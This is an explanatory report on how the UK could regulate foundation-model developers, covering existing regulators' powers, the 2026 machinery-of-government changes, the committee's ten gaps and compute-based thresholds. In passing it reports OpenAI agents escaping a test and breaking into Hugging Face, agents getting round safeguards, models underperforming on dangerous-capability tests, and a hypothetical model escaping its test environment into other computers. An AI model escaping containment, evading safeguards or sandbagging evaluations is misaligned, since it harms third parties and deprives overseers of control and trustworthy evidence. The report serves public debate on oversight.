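# Designing a UK regulator for foundation models: powers, institutions, expertise and the role of existing regulators

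## What are foundation models, and who oversees AI in the UK now?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks and build into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models, and far more organisations use them. As of early December 2026, the UK has no statute on foundation models and no public body with legal power to supervise the companies that build them. Existing regulators oversee particular fields, such as finance or medicines, and a government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests advanced models when the companies agree to it. Politicians have argued since 2023 over whether this arrangement is enough.

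### One model inside a bank

Suppose a British bank wants an assistant in its app to answer customers' questions about their accounts. Training a model from scratch would be costly and far outside the bank's business, so it rents one. The company that trained the model is the developer. It gathered the training data, ran the computation that set the model's parameters (or weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds), tested the result and decided to release it. The bank is the deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or service. It writes the instructions that limit the assistant to current accounts and prohibit investment advice, connects the model to customer records, and decides when a member of staff should take over.

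The model usually runs on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company, not the bank. When a customer types a question, the bank's software sends it to those computers with the bank's instructions and some account data, and receives a reply. The bank can test the replies as much as it likes, but it cannot inspect the training data and sees only the results of the developer's safety tests that the developer chooses to share.

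Suppose the bank's assistant quotes the wrong overdraft charge. If the bank's instructions were out of date, the bank can correct them. If the fault is in the model, a hospital and a local council that built on the same model may have it too, and none of the three can fix the model itself. This is the basic practical reason for scrutinising developers as well as deployers.

A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model can lose this status without changing if rivals overtake it. The bank's assistant probably does not need a frontier model. The policy debate concentrates on frontier models because new and dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than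 anyone's ability to manage the risks.

The bank could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The bank could keep the model on its own machines and retrain it on transcripts from its call centre. Customer data would then stay in-house, and no supplier could switch the model off. But the developer could no longer see how people use the model, or recall it if someone found a dangerous flaw. The MPs noted that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Open-weight models also make it harder to distinguish developers from users, since a bank that retrains a model heavily starts to look like a developer itself.

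### What kinds of public body there are

AISI is a unit inside a government department, the simplest type of institution. Civil servants staff it, a minister answers for it in Parliament, and it has no separate legal existence. Ministers can set up such a unit in weeks and move, merge or close it just as easily.

An executive agency, such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, is legally part of a department but has its own chief executive, budget and defined job. Ministers can create and close executive agencies without an Act of Parliament. In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, they announced the end of Public Health England, an executive agency, and replaced it the following year.

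Parliament can also create an arm's-length body by statute, with its own legal personality and board, as it did with Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government often counts executive agencies as arm's-length bodies too, so the label alone is a poor guide to a body's independence.

Establishing a body by statute makes three practical differences. First, Parliament can give it the power to demand a developer's test results, inspect premises and impose fines, whereas an official without statutory powers can only ask for the results, and the developer can decline. Second, Parliament can place duties on the body, such as consulting before it makes rules or giving reasons for a decision, and a company or campaign group that thinks the body has neglected them can go to court. Third, ministers generally need Parliament's agreement to abolish it. However, a statutory body may do only what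 the law permits, and widening its remit usually means waiting for parliamentary time, which is a drawback in a field that changes from month to month.

A public body can enforce the law without having its own founding statute. The medicines agency has none, but its staff enforce medicines law on behalf of the health secretary. Parliament could similarly give a minister powers over developers and leave a unit like AISI to exercise them. The unit could then compel developers to comply, but it would still lack a statutory body's protection from abolition.

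### The existing regulators

Seven sectoral regulators come up most often in discussions of AI. "Sectoral regulator" here means any existing regulator whose remit is limited to a particular field, even a broad one such as personal data.

| Regulator | Field | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | How organisations of every kind use personal data | Statutory |
| Ofcom | Broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety | Statutory |
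| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection, with extra powers over the largest digital firms | Non-ministerial government department set up by statute |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The conduct of financial firms and markets | Company with statutory powers |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medicines and medical devices, including some software | Executive agency |
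| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Health and safety at work in Great Britain | Statutory |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Discrimination and human rights law in Great Britain | Statutory |

Several of these regulators could question the bank about its assistant, because the bank offers the service. The FCA could ask whether it treats customers fairly, the ICO could ask what happens to their account data, and the EHRC could ask whether the assistant serves disabled customers worse than others.

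The same holds when the danger comes from frontier models that the bank does not use. In a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told financial firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences, to respond at the speed of AI-driven attacks, and to be ready to recover from disruption. The advice is sensible, but it places no obligation on the companies whose models make the attacks faster.

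### Policy from 2023 to July 2026

This division of labour was deliberate. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published a white paper on AI regulation in March. Ministers declined to create an AI regulator, arguing that it would add confusion and interfere with the work of existing expert bodies. Instead, they set out five principles for those bodies to apply within their own fields. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists all five: AI should be safe, secure and robust, people should be able to find out how it works, it should treat them fairly, someone should be accountable for it, and anyone it harms should be able to contest the outcome and seek redress. The principles had no statutory force, so a regulator could ignore them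 without breaking the law.

By February 2024, when the UK government responded to the consultation on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers had begun to see a weakness in regulating AI by its use. This approach works best when a product has one use, but a highly capable general-purpose model has thousands, and its risks may arise in the developer's laboratory before any sectoral regulator has a reason to look. The government therefore considered binding duties for the few developers of such models, but decided not to legislate until it understood the risks better and could tell whether voluntary commitments were working. In the meantime, it offered existing regulators £10 million to build up their capability, a small sum to share among them. According to PoliticsHome, this was part of a £100 million package, of which nearly £90 million went to research hubs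 and a partnership with the United States.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim in softer words, but no bill followed. In February 2025 ministers renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented its work as part of safeguarding national security in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), but the change did not make it a regulator. When peers asked about the missing bill in November 2025, the minister said the government could not confirm the timing of any such law, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

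By May 2026 ministers were defending the arrangement on its merits. In a Commons exchange printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP argued that voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient. The minister replied that regulations already covered AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 let ministers bring previously unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Those powers concern what a chatbot shows its users, not how a developer trains a model or tests it before release.

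In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer offered an explanation for why two governments of different parties both held back from legislating on AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said that the United States fears falling behind China, while the UK fears impeding growth and points to Europe as a warning. The peer added that the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety. This explanation fits the record reasonably well, since ministers have seldom denied that developers might need duties and have mostly said that the time was wrong.

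### The reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost at once. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 July. The UK government's fact sheet on its *Machinery of Government changes* justified the decision on the grounds that technology is the foundation of all industry and public services and so does not belong in a department of its own. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) reported mixed reactions. DSIT had built up real expertise, but critics also saw low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on policy.

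It took nearly two months for ministers to set out where everything had gone. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, described the letter in which three of them did so in September:

- The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new central office that combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office, took AISI and the adoption of AI across the civil service. Overall AI strategy sits there too.
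- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds, took AI growth, investment and infrastructure, along with semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, under Lisa Nandy, took cyber security, digital government, broadband and oversight of the technology sector. It also became the department responsible for the ICO.
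- The prime minister's office and the Treasury share the AI Economics Institute.

A "small number of policy areas" still had no department when ministers wrote the letter, and some staff did not yet know where they would work. Ball noted that oversight of Ofcom, which two departments had shared, went wholly to Nandy's department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now works for both the prime minister's office and the business department and attends Cabinet without being a full member. Ball worried that Burnham had embedded AI policy everywhere and so spread it too thinly for anyone to grasp.

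Some of these functions had only recently come to DSIT when they moved again. The DSIT (2026) accounting statement, published a week before the department's abolition, records that it took over responsibility for cyber security from the Cabinet Office only in June 2025. The Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for public services, had also come from the Cabinet Office, in 2024, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Ball reported that it too would go to the culture department. Ministers moved AISI without a vote in Parliament, because it is a unit and they may move units as they please. The move brought it closer to the prime minister, but another prime minister could move it out again, or wind it up, also without a vote.

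Burnham also created an AI Taskforce inside the new central office. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce itself reports to Narayan, who leads its work, and to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. The UK government's press release announcing it, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, describes the Taskforce's purpose as directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy, and compares it to the taskforce that bought Covid-19 vaccines. Most of the stated remit concerns growth and better public services. The Taskforce can press departments to act, but it has no legal power over developers.

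### Autumn 2026

The new government inherited the question of whether to pass an AI law and did not settle it. The Guardian reported on 18 September that work during 2026 on making pre-release testing compulsory had lapsed. Three weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a global leader on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

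Narayan gave Parliament a fuller account on 12 October in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which said that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products. The measures that followed were mostly about resilience: wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, plans for responding when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cause serious harm, and possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the Lords. Narayan also reported that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to retain AISI's ability to test models before release. The need for those talks shows that the arrangement has little basis in law.

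In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI but said it is not a regulator. The MPs warned that a developer that cooperates only by choice can still withhold a new model until its release, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. They identified ten gaps in the UK's framework and recommended legislation as part of the remedy.

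Burnham's tone changed sharply on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned, with much stated uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. He also cited the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows him proposing four principles: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, welcomed the principles as close to the committee's own and asked whether the companies would go along with them. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly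 from his conversations with those companies.

The same day, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who take decisions on behalf of the whole government, so this one could settle the disagreements between departments that had slowed policy in the autumn. Like the Taskforce, it has no powers over companies. Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent, rather than requiring it, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to turn the four principles into an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

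He did not promise a domestic law. The next day, Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that principles are not laws. On 6 December Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed a domestic law. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported his view that such a law could not slow the most advanced AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Reynolds also opposed making independent pre-release testing a legal duty and warned that a British law could leave the country without access to the best models. Byrne maintained that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The government had no bill on foundation models before Parliament at the time.

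## What can existing UK regulators not do about foundation models?

Parliament has not given any regulator powers for the purpose of making the development of foundation models safe. Several existing regulators can demand documents from a company like Google or OpenAI, and one recently got ten developers to change how they handle data or promise to. But Parliament gave each regulator its powers for a particular purpose, such as protecting personal data or keeping markets competitive, and a regulator that used them for something else would be acting unlawfully.

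### Data protection

Of the five regulators considered here, the ICO has powers that extend furthest into model development. Developers train models on vast amounts of text and images, much of it about identifiable people, so data protection law applies to the training as well as to the finished product. The ICO can send a developer an information notice, a legal demand for documents or data with a penalty for refusal or false answers. It can also inspect how the company handles personal data, order it to stop processing that data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

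On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that all ten large developers it had scrutinised had changed their practices or committed to do so. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They agreed to explain more clearly how they use personal information in training and to give people better ways to exercise their rights. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the commitments followed a call for evidence, and the ICO says it will check that the companies keep them. The ICO also accepts that some problems remain open, including how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them.

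The ICO then turned to AI agents, contacting several developers after reports that agents had got round safeguards (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). If an agent slips past a safeguard and reads customer files, the ICO can ask the developer how it happened. But it has no ground to act if the agent slips past a safeguard on a machine that holds no personal data, or if a developer finds in testing that its new model can write dangerous malware. Heaton points out that even where personal data is involved, responsibility for an agent rests mostly with the business that uses it.

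### Competition

The CMA can demand documents from a developer when it examines a merger, studies a market or suspects a breach of competition or consumer law. Since January 2025 it has also had stronger powers over firms that it designates as having "strategic market status", meaning large firms with entrenched power in some digital activity. It can set rules of conduct for these firms and require them to carry out tests or demonstrations.

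Two cases show how the CMA uses these powers. In March 2025 it closed an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after deciding that Microsoft's influence over the company had not grown into control. The safety of OpenAI's models had no bearing on that decision. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search. The designation covered the AI summaries above Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google should let publishers keep their work out of those summaries without losing their place in ordinary search.

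That remedy does affect how a developer uses material in its models, and it could matter a great deal to newspapers. But the CMA can make such orders only to secure fair dealing, open choice, or trust and transparency for the firm's users. A developer that competes fairly and makes honest claims about a dangerous model breaks none of the laws the CMA enforces.

### Online safety

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which places duties on services where users share content with each other, on search services and on sites that publish pornography. These duties concern illegal content and content that is harmful to children. Ofcom can demand information from those services and from anyone else who appears to hold what it needs for its online safety work, which could include a developer, but the duties themselves fall on the service.

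The case of Grok shows that this fits foundation models awkwardly. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network, after people used Grok, a chatbot made by the affiliated company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The images circulated on X, so X's duties applied. People could also make such images in the separate Grok app, but in February Ofcom explained that it could not investigate the making of illegal images there because the Act does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom's authority therefore depended on which service people used, although the same company's technology was behind both. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation into X in mid-October.

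Ministers can now close that gap using the powers over chatbots that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave them. Even if they did, Ofcom could not make xAI test whether the next version of Grok would help someone attack a power station.

### Finance and medicine

The FCA can demand records from the firms it authorises, restrict their business and order them to compensate customers. A developer that sells a model to one of these firms, such as a lender, does not need authorisation, so the FCA mostly has to act through the lender. FCA rules require many firms that outsource important services to secure access to the supplier's relevant data and premises, for themselves and for the regulator. But this access covers only the service the lender bought, and a small lender is unlikely to be able to negotiate access to information about how the model was made.

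More directly, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The FCA and the Bank of England can then demand information from the supplier and give it directions. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged ministers to use this power on AI and cloud companies, and complained that they had designated nobody in the regime's first year. Designation would give the regulators authority over a developer, but only over its services to finance, and the regime is mainly meant to keep those services running.

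Whether the MHRA can regulate a product depends on what its maker says it is for. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, and the MHRA can demand evidence about it and suspend its supply. A developer that offers a general model and makes no medical claim is usually outside these rules, even if thousands of doctors use the model. If another company builds a diagnostic tool on that model, that company has to show that the whole product is safe, including the model, even though it cannot inspect how the model was trained. The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Better rules could clarify what the company has to show, but they would not give it access to the developer's records.

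### The committee's ten gaps

People who have reviewed this patchwork disagree about whether to extend it or add to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, responded to the 2023 white paper with *Regulating AI in the UK*. It warned that regulators' powers varied greatly and that many regulators could not force developers to follow the government's principles. It suggested exploring both common powers for existing regulators and a new capability aimed at developers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, went further and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

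The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has listed ten gaps. The table sorts them by whether Parliament could close each one just by giving existing regulators wider powers.

| Gap | Would wider powers for existing regulators close it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate liability and redress | Mostly | Courts and regulators already decide who pays for harm; Parliament could move more of the burden to developers |
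| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Mostly | Parliament could protect staff who report to an existing regulator, though someone there must understand the report |
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Partly | The MHRA can set a tolerable error rate for a scan reader, but help with making weapons belongs to no regulator's field |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Partly | Regulators can collect reports of failures in use, but not of failures inside a laboratory |
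| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Partly | A regulator can suspend a use in its own field, but not a model's general release |
| No statutory access to models | No | The access that matters most comes before release, when the model has no users |
| No independent verification of safety claims | No | The claims concern training and internal tests |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | No | All of this happens before a deployer is involved |
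| No safety evidence before release | No | A general model has no particular use on which a sectoral regulator could judge it |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No | Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator of uses arrives too late |

Liability is the clearest case for reform without a new supervisor. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot or prevent harm. Parliament could limit the contract terms that allow this. A claimant would still have to prove what the developer knew, which is easier if the developer was required to record it.

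Risk thresholds are hard to set. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. No regulator can settle that disagreement by gathering more data. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. This seems right, because although an official can measure how often a model gives useful help with a weapon, the public has a claim to decide what rate is acceptable.

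The table's partial answer on incidents reflects a case from July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask what rules exist on reporting such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A company that suffers a break-in may have to tell the ICO if it loses personal data, but no British rule requires a developer to report that its agents escaped a test.

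A developer that invites independent verification can also limit what the verifier publishes. When Byrne questioned Burnham on 30 November, he said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. According to Byrne's transcript, the prime minister suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Without a statute, those experts would work on terms the laboratories accept.

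The remaining gaps concern how models are developed, and the government's own experts have moved closer to the committee's view of them. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI proposes to work out better practices with developers, and some of these could later inform technical standards, but it does not seek to mandate requirements. Giving the FCA more powers over banks, or Ofcom more powers over websites, would not create requirements for how models are developed either.

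The committee does not think supervising developers would be enough by itself. It sets out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Existing regulators could do much of the work on rights and known risks. Enforcing a duty to prevent harm during development would need someone able to observe that process.

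### Regulate the use or the model?

The government objects to a model regulator because risk depends on what people do with a model. A witness putting the Alan Turing Institute's view said in evidence to the UK Parliament that using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment. The regulator that knows a field may therefore be the best one to write any new rules for it. A model regulator would have to set one standard for both uses, which would be either too strict for poetry or too lax to protect patients.

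Existing law partly supports this argument. In January 2026 Narayan listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules among those that already apply to AI, according to Westminster Brief. By relying on these rules, a government avoids creating a second set for companies that already answer to a regulator, and avoids guessing which of a model's thousands of possible uses will matter.

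In April, an MP asked Narayan about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that regulators should oversee the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI was building the evidence on the risks (Westminster Brief prints the exchange). But the question concerned systems that had not yet been built or used. "Vast majority" also implies that regulation at the point of use is wrong for a minority of systems, and ministers have not said who should oversee those.

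In the essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie discusses that minority and urges Burnham to deliver Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules. Ritchie also co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) with Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman, a study of British AI regulation that proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Neither work proposes abolishing regulation of uses. Ritchie compares regulating both models and uses to road safety, where some rules govern how people drive and others require every car to have seatbelts.

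One argument for regulating developers directly, made by Ritchie, is that it is cheaper and spares companies overlapping rules. For example, a regulator may want models to resist jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. It can ask the developer, which has the skill and means to fix the weakness, or make the same demand of thousands of intermediaries that lack both.

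How much model regulation would save depends on how much of firms' testing overlaps. Suppose that 1,000 British firms use the same model and each spends £20,000 on checking it, for a total of £20 million. If a quarter of that money goes on finding weaknesses that all users share, and the developer could find them once for £1 million, the country saves £4 million. If three quarters goes on shared weaknesses, the saving is £14 million. The rest of the spending would still be needed because, for example, a hospital has to check how the model behaves with its own patients' notes. Model regulation can therefore be cheaper, but nobody seems to have measured the real proportion, so it is unproven that it will be. The case that it is cheaper would also be weaker if the new regulator asked for paperwork and sectoral regulators kept asking for their own.

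Apart from the question of cost, Ritchie argues that only the developer can mitigate some harms, such as those from a model that makes it easier to build a biological weapon, or one that escapes human control and does damage without any user. The essay also describes how Anthropic handled Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic chose which businesses got early access to prepare their defences. AISI examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in the plan. The plan may have been good, but the decision affected British banks and hospitals before any of them had used the model, so a regulator that oversees only the uses of models had nothing to regulate.

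### One defect, three users

Suppose a developer updates a popular model to make its answers shorter, and as a side effect the model drops the word "not" or its equivalent when summarising about one in 500 long documents. A lender uses the model to summarise 10,000 loan applications a month, a hospital uses it to summarise 2,000 referral letters, and a search service uses it to write five million summaries of web pages. On average, that makes 20 faulty summaries at the lender, four at the hospital and 10,000 at the search service.

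At the lender, an applicant who has *not* missed a payment appears to have missed several. The FCA would see complaints about unfair refusals and could make the lender stop using the tool and provide redress to its customers. The ICO would see inaccurate personal data. It could question the developer as well as the lender if the developer processes applications on the lender's behalf, but the lender is legally responsible for the data's accuracy.

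The hospital's four errors are the most dangerous, since one of the wrongly summarised letters might say that a patient should not take a certain drug. If the summarising tool counts as a medical device, the MHRA could investigate the company that sold it and suspend its supply. If the hospital instead gave its staff a general chatbot, the MHRA might have no product to suspend. Here too, the ICO could pursue the hospital over inaccurate records.

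The search service makes by far the most errors but might attract the least attention. A summary that reverses the advice on a medicine leaflet is usually neither illegal content nor content from which the Online Safety Act protects children, so Ofcom would have little basis to act. The CMA could act if the service misled consumers about how reliable its summaries were or broke a conduct rule, but it would be hard to treat a plain mistake as either.

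One good argument for regulating the uses of foundation models is that sector regulators know their fields well enough to judge how serious a mistake is. One mistake about a blood thinner matters more than ten thousand about film plots. Sector regulators can also decide what a wronged borrower deserves, which an inspector of AI laboratories could not.

But all of them would see only the effects of the fault. Twenty strange refusals in a month could be put down to careless staff, and four bad summaries in a hospital to bad luck. Even if the regulators compared notes and traced the fault to the update, none of them could order the developer to hand over the tests it ran before the change, restore the old version for every customer, warn everyone else who uses the model, or hold back the next update until it passed a test for dropped negatives. The developer might do all this voluntarily to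 protect its reputation. But if it thought the error rate tolerable, each deployer could only stop using the model, and a fourth user that had noticed nothing would keep using it.

A model regulator could give those orders if Parliament allowed it to, but it might not find the fault. Ritchie's regulator would oversee the most powerful models, and its staff would probably spend their time on cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They could miss a dropped "not" in an older, cheaper model. People who want one regulator both to save every deployer the cost of testing for shared faults and to address catastrophic risks are asking it to do two rather different jobs, because the first calls for a broad remit and the second for a narrow one.

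A different defect could appear before release, while the developer is still testing the update. The model might learn to get out of its test environment and into other companies' computers. No lender, hospital or search service would be using it yet, so the FCA, the MHRA and Ofcom would see nothing. The CMA would have no market to examine, and the ICO would hear of it only if personal data leaked. In a June 2026 Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer compared AI with nuclear technology but noted that private companies, rather than government laboratories, are doing the innovating. Officials were present for much of the early nuclear work, whereas they learn what happened in an AI laboratory only when the company decides to tell them, unless the law requires disclosure.

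## Which developers would be covered, and how would the regulator monitor them?

A law that requires developers to disclose information must define which developers it covers. Thousands of organisations train models of some kind, and most, such as a university group that classifies bird calls, need no special supervision. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, recommends exempting developers with few resources, at least at first. Parliament could set a threshold based on the computation used in training, the company's revenue or what the model can do in tests, or it could let the regulator name the companies.

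### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the computers perform about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

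By the formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25, operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, so the presumption would apply to this model. California's SB 53 applies only above 10^26, so it would not cover the model unless its developer trained it on more than about 42 trillion tokens.

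Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

The great advantage of this measure is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so it can notify the regulator before the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and three common practices make it a less reliable one.

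The first is further training after the main run, on problems with checkable answers, examples of good behaviour and particular skills. Both laws count at least some of this training, so a model's total can rise gradually. If our developer added 2 × 10^25 operations every three months, the model would cross California's threshold during the fourth quarter, perhaps long after everyone had assumed it was exempt.

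Compute used at run time does not count. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or if many copies work on a problem together. Our model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 8 × 10^16 operations, about two billionths of its training compute. A customer could use a thousand times more compute on each question without changing the model's legal status.

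Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a large one. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If our large model wrote one trillion of those tokens, that adds 8 × 10^23. The total is only about a quarter of the EU threshold, although the student may have picked up much of the large model's skill. If the large model belongs to a competitor, that company accounts for its expensive training, not the student's developer.

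For these reasons, a numerical threshold fixed in an Act would become outdated. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommends leaving thresholds mostly to ministers, regulators or expert bodies, who can revise them without a new Act.

### Revenue, ability and designation

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California uses the same figure for its heavier duties. Officials can check revenue in company accounts, and the threshold exempts start-ups. But although revenue shows how easily a company can afford the legal work, it doesn't show how dangerous its model is. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale would be exempt. Revenue alone would also cover large companies that don't develop models, such as supermarkets, so these laws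 have to combine it with another criterion.

A test of what a model can do measures the danger more directly. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants the UK to license developers, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* to use benchmarks of general intelligence alongside a threshold of 10^25 operations. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the regulator has the right to test it. Results also depend on the software that gives the model tools and instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that better software of this kind could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

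Designation would let the regulator name a company after considering all these factors together, much as the CMA does with the largest digital firms. It could cover a well-funded laboratory with no product, or the developer of a distilled model that performs alarmingly well in tests. But the CMA took about nine months to designate Google in search, and a frontier model can be out of date by then.

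Few developers publish their training compute, so nobody can say exactly how many companies each rule would cover. The ranges below are rough estimates for late 2026, based on public information about the largest models.

| Rule | Developers caught | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | 15 to 25 | Distilled models, and models that use few parameters at a time |
| More than 10^26 operations | 5 to 10 | Capable models slightly behind the frontier |
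| More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 5 to 8 | A well-funded laboratory with no sales |
| High scores in tests of dangerous abilities | 3 to 8 | Models that underperform in the test |
| Designation by the regulator | As many as it names | Companies it has not noticed or not finished assessing |

Registration and safety investigations need not have the same threshold, because registering takes far less work. Parliament could require registration at 10^25 FLOP of training compute and let the regulator designate which companies have further duties, including some below that threshold. The regulator would still have to keep track of perhaps two dozen companies, nearly all of them foreign.

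### What the developer puts on paper

Registration would give the regulator each developer's name, UK contact and list of models, with expected compute and dates for those still in training. The regulator could use this to work out whom to question and when. It would not know whether the list was complete, because a company might underestimate the compute a training run needs, or split a run between affiliates.

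Records from data centres would help the regulator to catch this. ControlAI proposes a separate licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which would require them to know who their customers are. That threshold is low enough to include many university clusters, because a hundred or so modern AI chips reach it. A data centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, so with a higher threshold the regulator would find the same large training runs with much less paperwork.

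The next document is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes the dangers it watches for, the thresholds that would make it act and what it would then do. Sixteen companies promised something like this at the Seoul summit in 2024. The regulator can compare a company's conduct with its promises, and a duty to publish makes it harder for the company to drop one quietly. But if the company both sets the thresholds and decides when it has crossed them, the regulator may learn little from the comparison.

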